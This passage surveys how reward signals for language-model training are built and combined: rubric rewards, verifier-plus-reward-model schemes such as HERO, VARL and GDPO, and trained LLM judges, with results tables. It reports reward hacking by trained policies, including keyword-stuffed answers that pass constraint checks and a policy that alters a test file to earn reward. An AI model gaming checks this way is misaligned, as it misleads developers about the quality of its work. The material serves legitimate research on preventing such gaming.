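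Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all assess clear organization and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that Block Dropout, a variant that groups similar criteria and removes them together, improved the gold score further.

On average, dropout doesn't change the relative importance of the criteria. It makes the reward for any one shortcut less steady, but it can't correct a mistaken criterion or add a missing one.

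### The human input that remains

In Weng and colleagues' system, language models write the rubrics and programs and assign the scores, without preference labels or reference answers. People still influence the reward by choosing the prompts, writing the instructions that tell a model what a good rubric contains, and deciding how to combine the scores. The models' own training, which probably included human feedback, also affects the standards they use to write and apply the rubrics. A developer using these models inherits any preferences learned from that feedback but cannot inspect the judgments behind them.

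People also notice failures that the rubrics allow. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies sometimes wrote an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. They fixed this by adding a criterion to every checklist, which required the response to address the request directly, without unnecessary information and in a suitable tone.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer. Rubrics that other models wrote without references gave scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, so the reference answer made more difference than most changes of model. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those a model wrote with a reference. Experts were still needed, because the reference answers stood in for expert knowledge and physicians wrote the rubrics used in the final test.

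Expert time may be better spent choosing criteria than marking responses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the panel models agreed with expert markers about as well as human markers agree with one another. But a model that applies a given criterion this reliably can still fail to detect that the criterion is wrong, as with the "immulcifiers", or that the rubric omits something important.

### What a list of criteria misses

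Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether a policy improves overall when the judge applies the rubric well. They had the panel of models compare the medical policy's responses from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality rating fell by 1.02 points. The science policy trained with the same judge came closer to matching its starting point, but the panel, judging without a rubric, still preferred it on only 37.6% of prompts.

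This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. Responses also became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance.

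HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its weight on what a response contains. This helps explain why the same policy kept improving on HealthBench while the panel judged its responses worse overall. A gain on HealthBench, the main evidence in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore does not show that people would prefer the responses.

The judges working without a rubric were also language models, and no people compared the responses. LLM judges often favour longer answers, though, so that bias doesn't easily explain their preference for the shorter original responses.

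A weighted sum treats the criteria as separate, so it can miss problems with the answer as a whole. An explanation of opportunity cost can contain a correct definition, a good example and a useful warning, but in an order that confuses a beginner. Weng and colleagues include an overall rating to catch such problems, but this reintroduces a score whose reasons are unclear. They also reduce its weight during training, so it counts least at the end, when the policy has had the most time to exploit the rubric.

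Developers could instead penalize errors and unnecessary content more heavily, or update the rubrics as the policy changes. Updating matters because a rubric writer can list in advance most of the facts a good answer should contain, but cannot predict all the ways a policy will learn to pad it.

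## Mixing a verifier and a reward model in one score

Weng and colleagues averaged the results of programmatic checks with an LLM judge's scores, so a dull story of the right length could beat a good one of the wrong length. Developers who score a response with both a verifier and a learned reward model have to decide how much a high learned score can make up for a failed check. They have tried adding the two signals, counting the learned score only if the response passes the check, and using the learned score only to rank responses with the same check result.

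### Three ways to combine the signals

Suppose four rollouts answer the question about the length of a journey. Two give the correct answer and pass the check. A reward model scores the four at 3, 7, 5 and 1.

| Response | Check | Learned score | Sum | Gate | Ranking within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Right, polished | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1.05 |
| Wrong, polished | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
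| Wrong, one line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |

The sum ranks the polished wrong answer above the plain correct one. GRPO would give the four responses advantages of −0.2, +1.4, +0.2 and −1.4, so the update would make a correct answer less likely and a wrong one more likely. This happens whenever the reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one by more than the weight on the check. A weight above 2 would prevent it here, but the gap may be wider on another prompt because a reward model's scores have no fixed limits.

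*FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, shows the effect in training. Its checks give scores between 0 and 1, while its reward model's output is unbounded. When the researchers added the raw output to the check scores, the reward model's score reached 28.7, but geometric correctness ended at only 0.38, with a wide margin of error over three runs. Runs that first scaled down the reward model's output consistently scored well on the checks.

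The gate in the table multiplies the learned score by the result of the check, so every right answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one if the learned scores are positive. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, however, and a right answer that scored −2 would get a lower reward than a wrong one, which gets 0. Because all failures get the same reward, a group with no passes still produces no update. A correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects also gets 0.

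*IFDECORATOR* (2025) uses a stricter gate for instruction following. A response earns 1 if it passes every programmatic check, meets every criterion that an LLM judges, and passes a further LLM check of whether it does what the user wanted. Otherwise it earns 0. Strengths therefore can't offset a failure, but good and excellent responses that pass every check earn the same reward.

Ranking within groups also keeps right answers above wrong ones, but it preserves some differences among the wrong answers. The values in the last column come from HERO, a method described below.

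### Agentic Reward Modeling

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, add the signals. Their system, RewardAgent, published in February 2025, computes

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\,r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_{i\in A_x}w_i\,a_i(x,y)$$

where *r*_RM is the score from ArmoRM, a preference reward model, *a_i* is the result of check *i*, and *A_x* is the set of checks that suit the prompt.

A language model called the router reads the prompt and a short description of each check, then chooses which checks to run. The factuality check finds the claims on which two responses differ, writes search queries, collects evidence from a search engine or from a model's own knowledge, and scores each response from 0 to 1. Checking only the differences takes fewer searches than checking every claim. The instruction-following check extracts exact requirements, such as a length limit, writes a Python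 program to test each one, and repairs any program that crashes. Its score is the share of requirements that the response meets. A component called the judger then adds up all the scores, each with a weight of 1.

Peng and colleagues describe both checks as verifiable, but only running the programs is deterministic. A language model decides what to check, writes the code and interprets the evidence. Although the parts of the score have equal weights, a part whose scores vary more between responses affects the ranking more.

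The first test measured how often each scoring method picked the better of two responses. ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5% on three sets of pairs, and RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini running the checks averaged 72.5%. When GPT-4o mini only rated each response and its rating was added to ArmoRM's score, accuracy was between 55% and 59% on every set. The gain therefore came from the checking procedure and not just from a second model's opinion. Using a search engine lowered RewardAgent's average slightly, to 70.3%, perhaps because some retrieved text was irrelevant.

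Routing mistakes greatly reduced accuracy with a weaker model. With Llama-3-8B as the router and factuality checker, RewardAgent was right on 52.9% of JudgeBench's knowledge questions, barely better than ArmoRM's 51.9%. Always choosing the factuality check for these questions raised accuracy to 73.1%.

They then used the rewards for best-of-*n* selection. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses from Llama-3-8B and 32 from GPT-4o, and kept each model's highest-scoring response. RewardAgent's choices were better than ArmoRM's on factual questions and on two tests of instruction following.

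For DPO, a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.

| Zephyr-7B | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM chose the pairs | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 | 6.0 |
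| RewardAgent chose the pairs | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 | 6.1 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the model worse at recalling facts (TriviaQA), and adding the checks prevented this. RewardAgent's advantage was less consistent when the responses came from other models. In that setting, the model trained on RewardAgent's pairs scored lower on TruthfulQA, CELLO and MT-Bench than the one trained on ArmoRM's.

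These experiments optimized the summed score only weakly. Best-of-32 selects from responses that the policy already writes, and DPO used a fixed set of pairs, so neither method let the policy learn by trial and error which polished wrong answers earn a high total. Peng and colleagues chose DPO over reinforcement learning because it needs less computation.

### A preference score after instruction checks

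In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used a gate in reinforcement learning. Their verifier checks constraints such as a minimum length or a required keyword, and training on the verifier alone could produce responses that ignored the request. For example, one prompt combined a question about a flower shop's profits with constraints on length, keywords and highlighting. The response was just the keywords, highlighted and repeated.

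They added a score *S* from a general preference reward model. If *V* is the reward from the checks, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The cut-off of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score over a large set of responses. The table compares an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before training to versions of it trained on each reward. IFBench tests types of constraint that did not appear in training, and AlpacaEval 2 tests general chat.

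| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checks, then preference score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference score restored most of the lost chat quality, but the model kept less than a quarter of its gain on IFBench. The two trained versions may differ in other settings, such as training length, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

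Two details could weaken this formula. A preference model's scores have no common zero point, so one cut-off may not suit every prompt. If every rollout for a prompt scores above 7, they all get the same bonus and the preference score has no effect. The preference score also counts whenever *V* is above zero, even if the response misses some constraints. If each constraint is worth 1, a response that meets one of three and scores above 7 gets 2, while a response that meets two but scores below 7 gets 1.5.

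Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in finished models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check. Three LLM judges rated this response 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 models the researchers compared, the version trained with RLVR followed constraints better than the DPO version but wrote lower-quality responses.

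Their remedy, CALIF, needs no reward model. It measures the probability, averaged over tokens, that the frozen reference model assigns to a response when given the request without the constraints. A list of five numbers, for example, is an improbable answer to a request for an explanation. Directly rewarding this probability led the policy to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict, so CALIF gives a fixed bonus of 0.1 only when the probability falls within a range.

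The researchers set the range separately for each prompt by sampling two responses from the reference model before training, one written with the constraints and one without. The probability of the first is the lower limit, and the probability of the second is the upper limit. A response earns the bonus if its probability falls within the range and it passes at least one check. A response below the range keeps only its reward from the checks, and a response above the range earns nothing.

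Across five model settings, training on the checks alone raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. CALIF reached 34.6% and 4.59. Like Pyatkin and colleagues' gate, it gave up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, though some of that gain came from responses nobody would want. On three benchmarks that grade responses with rubrics, CALIF beat the original model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the checks alone beat it in 14. Language models judged quality throughout, so these results don't directly show what people would prefer.

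### How HERO works

Both methods use the learned score only for responses that pass at least one check. Tao and colleagues also wanted a policy to learn from groups in which every rollout fails. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), sorts the rollouts for a prompt into passes and failures, then uses the reward model to rank the responses in each group:

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the response fails}\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if it passes}\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon}$$

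Here *s* is the response's learned score, and *s*_min and *s*_max are the lowest and highest scores among rollouts with the same check result. The constant ε prevents division by zero. The formula gives failing responses a reward between −α and α, and passing responses a reward between 1 − β and 1 + β.

In the journey example, α and β are both 0.05. The passes have learned scores of 3 and 7, so *u* is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and their rewards are 0.95 and 1.05. The failures have learned scores of 5 and 1, so their rewards are 0.05 and −0.05. The polished wrong answer still gets a higher reward than the other wrong answer, but 0.9 less than the plain right one. Every pass gets a higher reward than every failure as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

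With these rewards, GRPO gives advantages of +0.90, +1.09, −0.90 and −1.09, close to the +1, +1, −1 and −1 that a pass/fail reward would give. A correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects would still get a negative advantage in such a group, no matter how highly the reward model scored it.

The learned score matters much more when every rollout fails. Suppose the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5. The effect then depends on whether GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as its standard formula does:

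| Learned score | Reward, α = 0.05 | Reward, α = 0.2 | Advantage with division, either α | Without division, α = 0.05 | Without division, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.2 | −1.18 | −0.044 | −0.175 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.1 | −0.51 | −0.019 | −0.075 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +0.17 | +0.006 | +0.025 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | +1.52 | +0.056 | +0.225 |

With division, the scale of the reward cancels out, so the advantages are the same for any range and the same as if the reward model had been used alone. A narrow range therefore doesn't limit the reward model in groups where every response fails, and the best-scoring failure can receive an update as strong as a correct answer would. Without division, the range does limit the reward model, and α = 0.05 keeps these updates small.

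HERO also multiplies every reward for a prompt by a weight. If σ_u is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for that prompt, and σ̄ is its running average over prompts, the weight is

$$w=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)}}$$

Tao and colleagues treat widely spread scores as a sign of a difficult, informative prompt. With *w*_min = 0.5, *w*_max = 2 and *k* = 5, a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25, and one whose spread is 0.5 above the average gets about 1.89. (These settings are from the paper's main text, but its appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6.) The weight is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so it too cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

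The researchers trained with GRPO in verl, an open-source library, and don't say whether their version divided by the standard deviation. They report that adding the weight raised the average on easy-to-verify tests from 60.8 to 62.0, and the score on HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems from their comparison of rewards, from 69.4 to 73.2. The second gain amounts to about ten problems. If they divided by the standard deviation, the weight had almost no effect on the advantages, and both gains were probably due to chance. If they didn't, the weight may have worked as intended.

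### HERO's results

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems, after a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. They compared HERO with each of its two parts used alone, a rule-based verifier and the AceMath-7B reward model.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model | Verifier | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
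| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row. Its largest lead was on hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems, where it scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the verifier and 54.6 for the reward model. In the other two hard-to-verify rows, it led the better of those two by 2.3 and 5.2 points. With OctoThinker-8B, a weaker starting model, its leads on the hard-to-verify tests were between 2.3 and 3.7 points.

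The paper's text misstates one of these averages. It gives 47.4 as the verifier's score on hard-to-verify tests after training on hard-to-verify problems, and concludes that the model ended below its starting point. The table lists 54.2 for those tests, above the starting model's 47.1. The 47.4 is the score on the easy-to-verify tests, where the model did fall below its starting 48.2.

A better verifier could have achieved part of the gain. When the researchers trained with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a model-based verifier, the policy scored 62.5 on the hard-to-verify tests after training on easy-to-verify problems, and 63.3 after training on the mixed set. HERO scored 3.8 points higher in the first case and 0.8 higher in the second. GPT-4o graded these tests by comparing each response with a reference answer.

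The hard-to-verify training set may also contain ordinary problems. The researchers had a model answer each problem and classed the problem as hard to verify if the answer failed the check, but an answer can fail either because of its format or because it is wrong.

The structure of the reward seems to matter more than the quality of the reward model. Replacing AceMath-7B with a 72-billion-parameter version raised the easy-to-verify average from 62.0 to 62.8 but lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 71.4. Weighted sums of the verifier and the reward model scored at most 58.7 on the easy-to-verify tests and 61.4 on HardVerify-Math. These scores are close to the verifier's own 58.3 and 61.0, so the sums mainly failed to improve on it, although the paper describes them as destabilising.

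Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the failures. With the reward for passes held fixed, adding this ranking raised the easy-to-verify average from 59.4 to 61.4 and the hard-to-verify score from 62.2 to 68.4. This suggests that groups with few or no passes contained useful information that the verifier alone could not provide.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model scores right answers above wrong answers to the same prompt, which their comparison at fixed thresholds could not show. For each group containing both, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one, using the verifier's verdicts as the truth. The average was 79% and the median 92%, but in 13.7% of groups the reward model did at best slightly better than chance. These results support using the model to separate right answers from wrong ones, but HERO uses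 it to rank responses with the same verdict, which the test does not measure.

Training on hard-to-verify problems collapsed when the reward model was the only source of reward. Its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. The final comparison lists 79.6% on MATH500 for this reward, presumably measured before the collapse.

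AceMath-7B scores mathematical solutions and doesn't model general human preferences. Its score for a failed solution mostly reflects how correct the solution looks, so it and the verifier both estimate correctness. HERO's results therefore don't show whether the method would work with a preference model, which might rank wrong answers by length or tone.

### VARL and flawed verifiers

HERO never ranks a failure above a pass, which is a mistake if the policy has found a way to cheat the verifier. VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), from *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, July 2026), uses a learned score that can cancel a pass.

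VARL learns from demonstrations instead of preferences. A second model, the discriminator, trains alongside the policy to tell human demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=V(x,y)\,D(x,y)$$

where *V* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a response is a demonstration. A bug fix has to pass the tests and also look like something a programmer would have written.

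If demonstrations have some feature with probability ρ and the policy's responses have it with probability π, the best possible discriminator gives

$$D=\frac{\rho}{\rho+\pi}$$

A feature four times as common in the policy's responses as in the demonstrations gets 0.2, and one equally common in both gets 0.5. The policy therefore loses reward when it overuses a successful pattern, which discourages it from writing the same kind of response every time. The average of *D* is highest when the policy matches the demonstrations exactly.

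The reward uses *D* itself because some other choices would penalize correct answers. With log *D*, for example, a passing response that looks exactly like a demonstration would get log 0.5, or about −0.69, while a failure would get 0.

On 500 Python bugs, one of three test tasks, VARL raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR. The VARL-trained model's edits were about as small as human edits, whereas the RLVR-trained model rewrote whole functions despite an instruction not to.

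For stories, the "verifier" was an LLM judge that compared each story with a human-written one, so this experiment combined two learned signals. VARL raised the win rate against human-written stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different, stronger model. RLVR's win rate was slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human-written stories.

The third task gave the policy a verifier it could cheat. The policy had to combine numbers to reach a target and return its solution with an unchanged test file, but it could earn the reward by altering the test. The policy trained with RLVR learned to do this almost every time. With a KL penalty, cheating stayed above 96% at every strength tested. With VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator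 learned to recognise altered tests once they became common. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people, and a tenth of them included cheating.

This task also allowed a direct comparison of adding the two rewards and multiplying them. Suppose the discriminator gives an altered test 0.05 and an honest attempt 0.5. Under a sum, an altered test that passes earns 1.05, while an honest attempt that fails earns 0.5. Under multiplication, the altered test earns 0.05 and an honest attempt that passes earns 0.5. In the experiment, the policy trained on the sum kept cheating, while multiplication discouraged it. On bug fixing, the two methods gave similar results because making small edits did not conflict with passing the tests.

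Multiplying the two signals lets either one reject a response, so VARL needs a discriminator that responds to relevant features. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. The researchers avoided this by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. They also note that training two models against each other can be unstable. A discriminator that rewards resemblance to demonstrations could also penalise a correct solution because people rarely write it.

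### Normalising each reward separately

Developers can also avoid mismatched scales by converting each reward into advantages before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, start from information that GRPO loses when it normalises a sum. Suppose a prompt has two rollouts and two pass/fail rewards. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one of the rewards, the advantages are −1 and +1. If the other earns both, they are still −1 and +1. (The paper uses the other form of the standard deviation and gets 0.71 instead of 1.)

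Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, then adds the results. The rollout that earns both rewards gets +2 instead of +1. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards.

In the journey example, the check gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the learned scores give −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 and −1.34. The totals are +0.55, +2.34, −0.55 and −2.34, so the plain right answer gains probability and the polished wrong one loses it. This fixes the reversal in the original sum, but a reversal is still possible. If the polished wrong answer had a learned score of 11 instead of 5, its total would be +0.43, higher than the plain right answer's +0.35.

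*SLIC* (2026), which trains small models to design analog circuits, applies a version of this idea that also works as a gate. It normalises validity over all candidate designs, but performance only over those the simulator could measure. In the journey example, the same rule would give 0, +2, −1 and −1, which puts both right answers above both wrong ones.

GDPO can still lose information. Liu and colleagues discuss three rollouts that earn 1, 1 and 0 from one reward and 0, 0 and 1 from another. The totals are equal, so GRPO provides no training signal, and they claim that GDPO would. But with equal weights, the normalised rewards are opposites (+0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 against −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41), so they cancel under GDPO too.

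The main experiments used only rule-based rewards. On a tool-use test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. Its output had the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO did not help, and the resulting models never produced the correct format.

A second experiment compared adding with gating. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and in a similar run with a smaller model, the policy maximised it within about 100 steps while accuracy fell. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a much larger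 effect, as the results on AIME show:

| Length reward | GRPO: correct | GRPO: too long | GDPO: correct | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any response | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Before training, the model was right 55.4% of the time and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the length limit. Only the combination of gating and GDPO improved both figures. Gating also led to more responses over the limit, which is reasonable if the developer values accuracy more than length.

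Though it studies image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) tests a combination of a Bradley-Terry preference reward and a yes/no checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. Training on the preference reward alone reduced faithfulness to the prompt by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone reduced the preference score by 2.5%. Training on both rewards with GDPO improved both scores, and faithfulness rose more than it did with the checklist alone over the same number of steps.

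## Learned judges that replace the verifier

Most of these hybrid rewards still need a verifier, so they help only where some check exists. Another proposal is to train a model to reason at length before it answers, as in RLVR, but to take the reward from a learned judge. If one judge could assess any response, developers could use the same method for mathematics and conversation.

### Reasoning before a chat answer

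Bhaskar and colleagues changed RLHF the least. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT), has the policy write reasoning *z* before its response *y*, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

where *r* is an ordinary preference reward model. It scores only the response, so reasoning earns credit only if it leads to a response that the reward model prefers.

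The researchers first fine-tuned these policies and their matched direct-answer versions on responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without a reasoning trace. The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks:

| Starting model | Direct, before RL | Reasoning, before RL | Direct, after RL | Reasoning, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
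| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |

The reasoning version finished ahead in all four cases, but reinforcement learning did not always create the lead. In the first two rows, the reasoning version was already ahead after fine-tuning, and its lead shrank during reinforcement learning. In the last two, the lead grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points and from 4.0 to 7.4. Results outside chat were mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning raised the final factual recall score from 24.5 to 30.3 but lowered the final creative writing score from 84.2 to 80.9. Language models judged the chat benchmarks, but human evaluators on WildBench also preferred the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B.

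The choice of reward model affected chat scores more than reasoning did. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 14.8 on chat when trained with ArmoRM and 39.0 when trained with a newer Skywork model. Reasoning added 3 to 6 points with each reward model tested. According to the paper, a strong reward model can maintain other abilities, but training with the newer Skywork model lowered the score on a general-knowledge test from 61.1 before reinforcement learning to 47.7.

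RLMT takes its reward from a model trained on human comparisons, without checking responses against ground truth. A policy can therefore use its reasoning to work out what the reward model scores highly. Bhaskar and colleagues found that policies that answered directly exploited surface features such as bullet lists, while reasoning policies used subtler tricks such as engagement bait.

### Training the judge on known answers

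*Reasoning over mathematical objects* uses a judge that also reasons. Its method, RLLM (reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model), first trains the judge with RLVR, then uses the judge to train the policy.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, took mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. They sampled 16 responses to each problem from Qwen3-1.7B, the policy they planned to train, and had GPT-OSS-120B label each response correct or incorrect. After balancing, they had 18,774 examples. The judge, Qwen3-32B, read a problem and a response, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. It received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.

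Judging is therefore a verifiable task in this stage, even though the original problems are hard to verify. If the judge writes eight judgments of an incorrect response and six call it incorrect, GRPO gives each of those six an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes the reasoning that led to the correct verdict more likely.

In the second stage, the policy writes eight responses to each problem. The judge reasons about each response and scores it, and GRPO uses only the scores. Only one of the judge's two versions sees the reference answer. The researchers switched off the policy's long-reasoning mode during training so that complete solutions fit within the length limit, and switched it on for the main tests.

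Training the judge on the policy's own responses should help it recognise that policy's mistakes. To test this, the researchers trained two other judges from Qwen3-32B, one on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one on responses from Qwen3-8B. Both became better at judging responses like those they had trained on. But the policies trained with them averaged 41.1% and 40.4% on five mathematics competitions, compared with 41.9% for the policy trained with an untrained Qwen3-32B judge and 43.4% for the one whose judge had trained on the policy's own responses. Those responses were collected before the policy was trained, so the judge may become less well matched as the policy changes.

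The scores on HMMT 2024, one of the five competitions, make these small differences uncertain. Several models score exactly 33.30% on it, which is unlikely if each score is an average over 16 attempts per problem, as the paper states. Without HMMT 2024, the trained judge's lead over the untrained one falls from 1.5 points to 0.3, and its lead over the two judges trained on other models' responses falls to 1.3.

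The mathematics reward uses no human preference labels. Ground truth enters through the judges' training labels, so it affects even the judge that never sees a reference answer. This may explain why that judge trained a better policy (43.4%) than GPT-OSS-120B did when used directly as a judge (41.3%). GPT-OSS-120B presumably had the reference answers when it labelled the responses, but not when it judged the policy. The ground truth is less certain than in ordinary RLVR because a language model labelled the responses and some problems were synthetic.

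### RLLM compared with RLHF and RLVR

The main comparison trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems that a rule-based checker could not verify, or on 3,000 that it could. The table gives the average on the five competitions:

| Reward | Hard-to-verify training problems | Easy-to-verify training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| RLHF: Skywork preference model | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| RLVR: Math-Verify, with reference answers | 35.7 | 39.6 |
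| RLLM: trained judge, no reference answers | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| RLLM: trained judge, with reference answers | 43.2 | 40.9 |

RLLM's lead over RLVR was 7 to 8 points on the hard-to-verify problems and less than 2 on the easy-to-verify ones, so the judge was most useful where the rule-based checker was weakest. The large lead does not depend on the doubtful competition scores. On a physics test with hard-to-verify answers, the policy's score rose from 15.6% to 18.8% with the judge that saw no reference answers and to 19.4% with the one that did, compared with 16.0% for RLVR. The judges had trained mainly on mathematics, so some of what they rewarded also helped in another checkable subject.

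In the comparison with RLHF, RLLM used a larger judge, with 32 billion parameters against Skywork's 8 billion, so smaller judges give a fairer test. An untrained Qwen3-1.7B judge raised the policy's average to 38.8%, above the 36.1% from the best scalar reward model. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge reached only 35.7%. It is therefore not enough for a judge to write out its reasoning if it is weak at mathematics.

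Training with a more accurate judge improved the policy in one experiment but not in another. The reference answer raised the trained judge's accuracy by about 10 points, to 92%, but did not improve the policy. Another experiment from the same paper used problems with complex mathematical answers. A small verifier fine-tuned for the task agreed with human labels on 83% of disputed cases, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 95%. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with the small verifier lowered its average score from 13.3% to 9.5%, while training it with GPT-OSS-120B raised the score to 31.8%.

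For chat, the researchers used 1,000 prompts from real conversations. The judge was an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy. It read two responses at a time and scored each from 0 to 10. Each response's reward was its average score over comparisons with all the others, in both orders. These are the results with the policy's reasoning mode on:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard v2: hard prompts | Arena Hard v2: creative writing |
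|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| RLHF: Athene preference model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| RLHF: Skywork preference model | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| RLLM: compares pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| RLLM: scores one response at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |

The judge that compared pairs did about as well as the better of the two preference models on AlpacaEval 2 and creative writing, and outperformed both on hard prompts. Judging each response separately, as in the mathematics experiments, gave lower scores on all three tests. Comparing eight responses in pairs requires 56 judgments instead of 8. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 graded the tests.

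RLLM is only loosely a single method, because the chat experiment changed the size of the judge, how it scored responses and, most importantly, whether it had any special training. The chat reward used no known answers or new preference labels. Human judgment entered through the prompts, the instructions to the judge and any preferences Qwen3-1.7B had already learned.

### A policy that grades itself

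Using the same model as policy and judge removes the need for a second model, but the judge may share the policy's mistakes. Suppose the policy sometimes counts 1 as a prime and gives 78 as the sum of the primes below 20. A judge with the same misconception would reward 78 and reject 77, and GRPO would make the mistake more common. Checking answers against a stored reference answer of 77 would prevent this.

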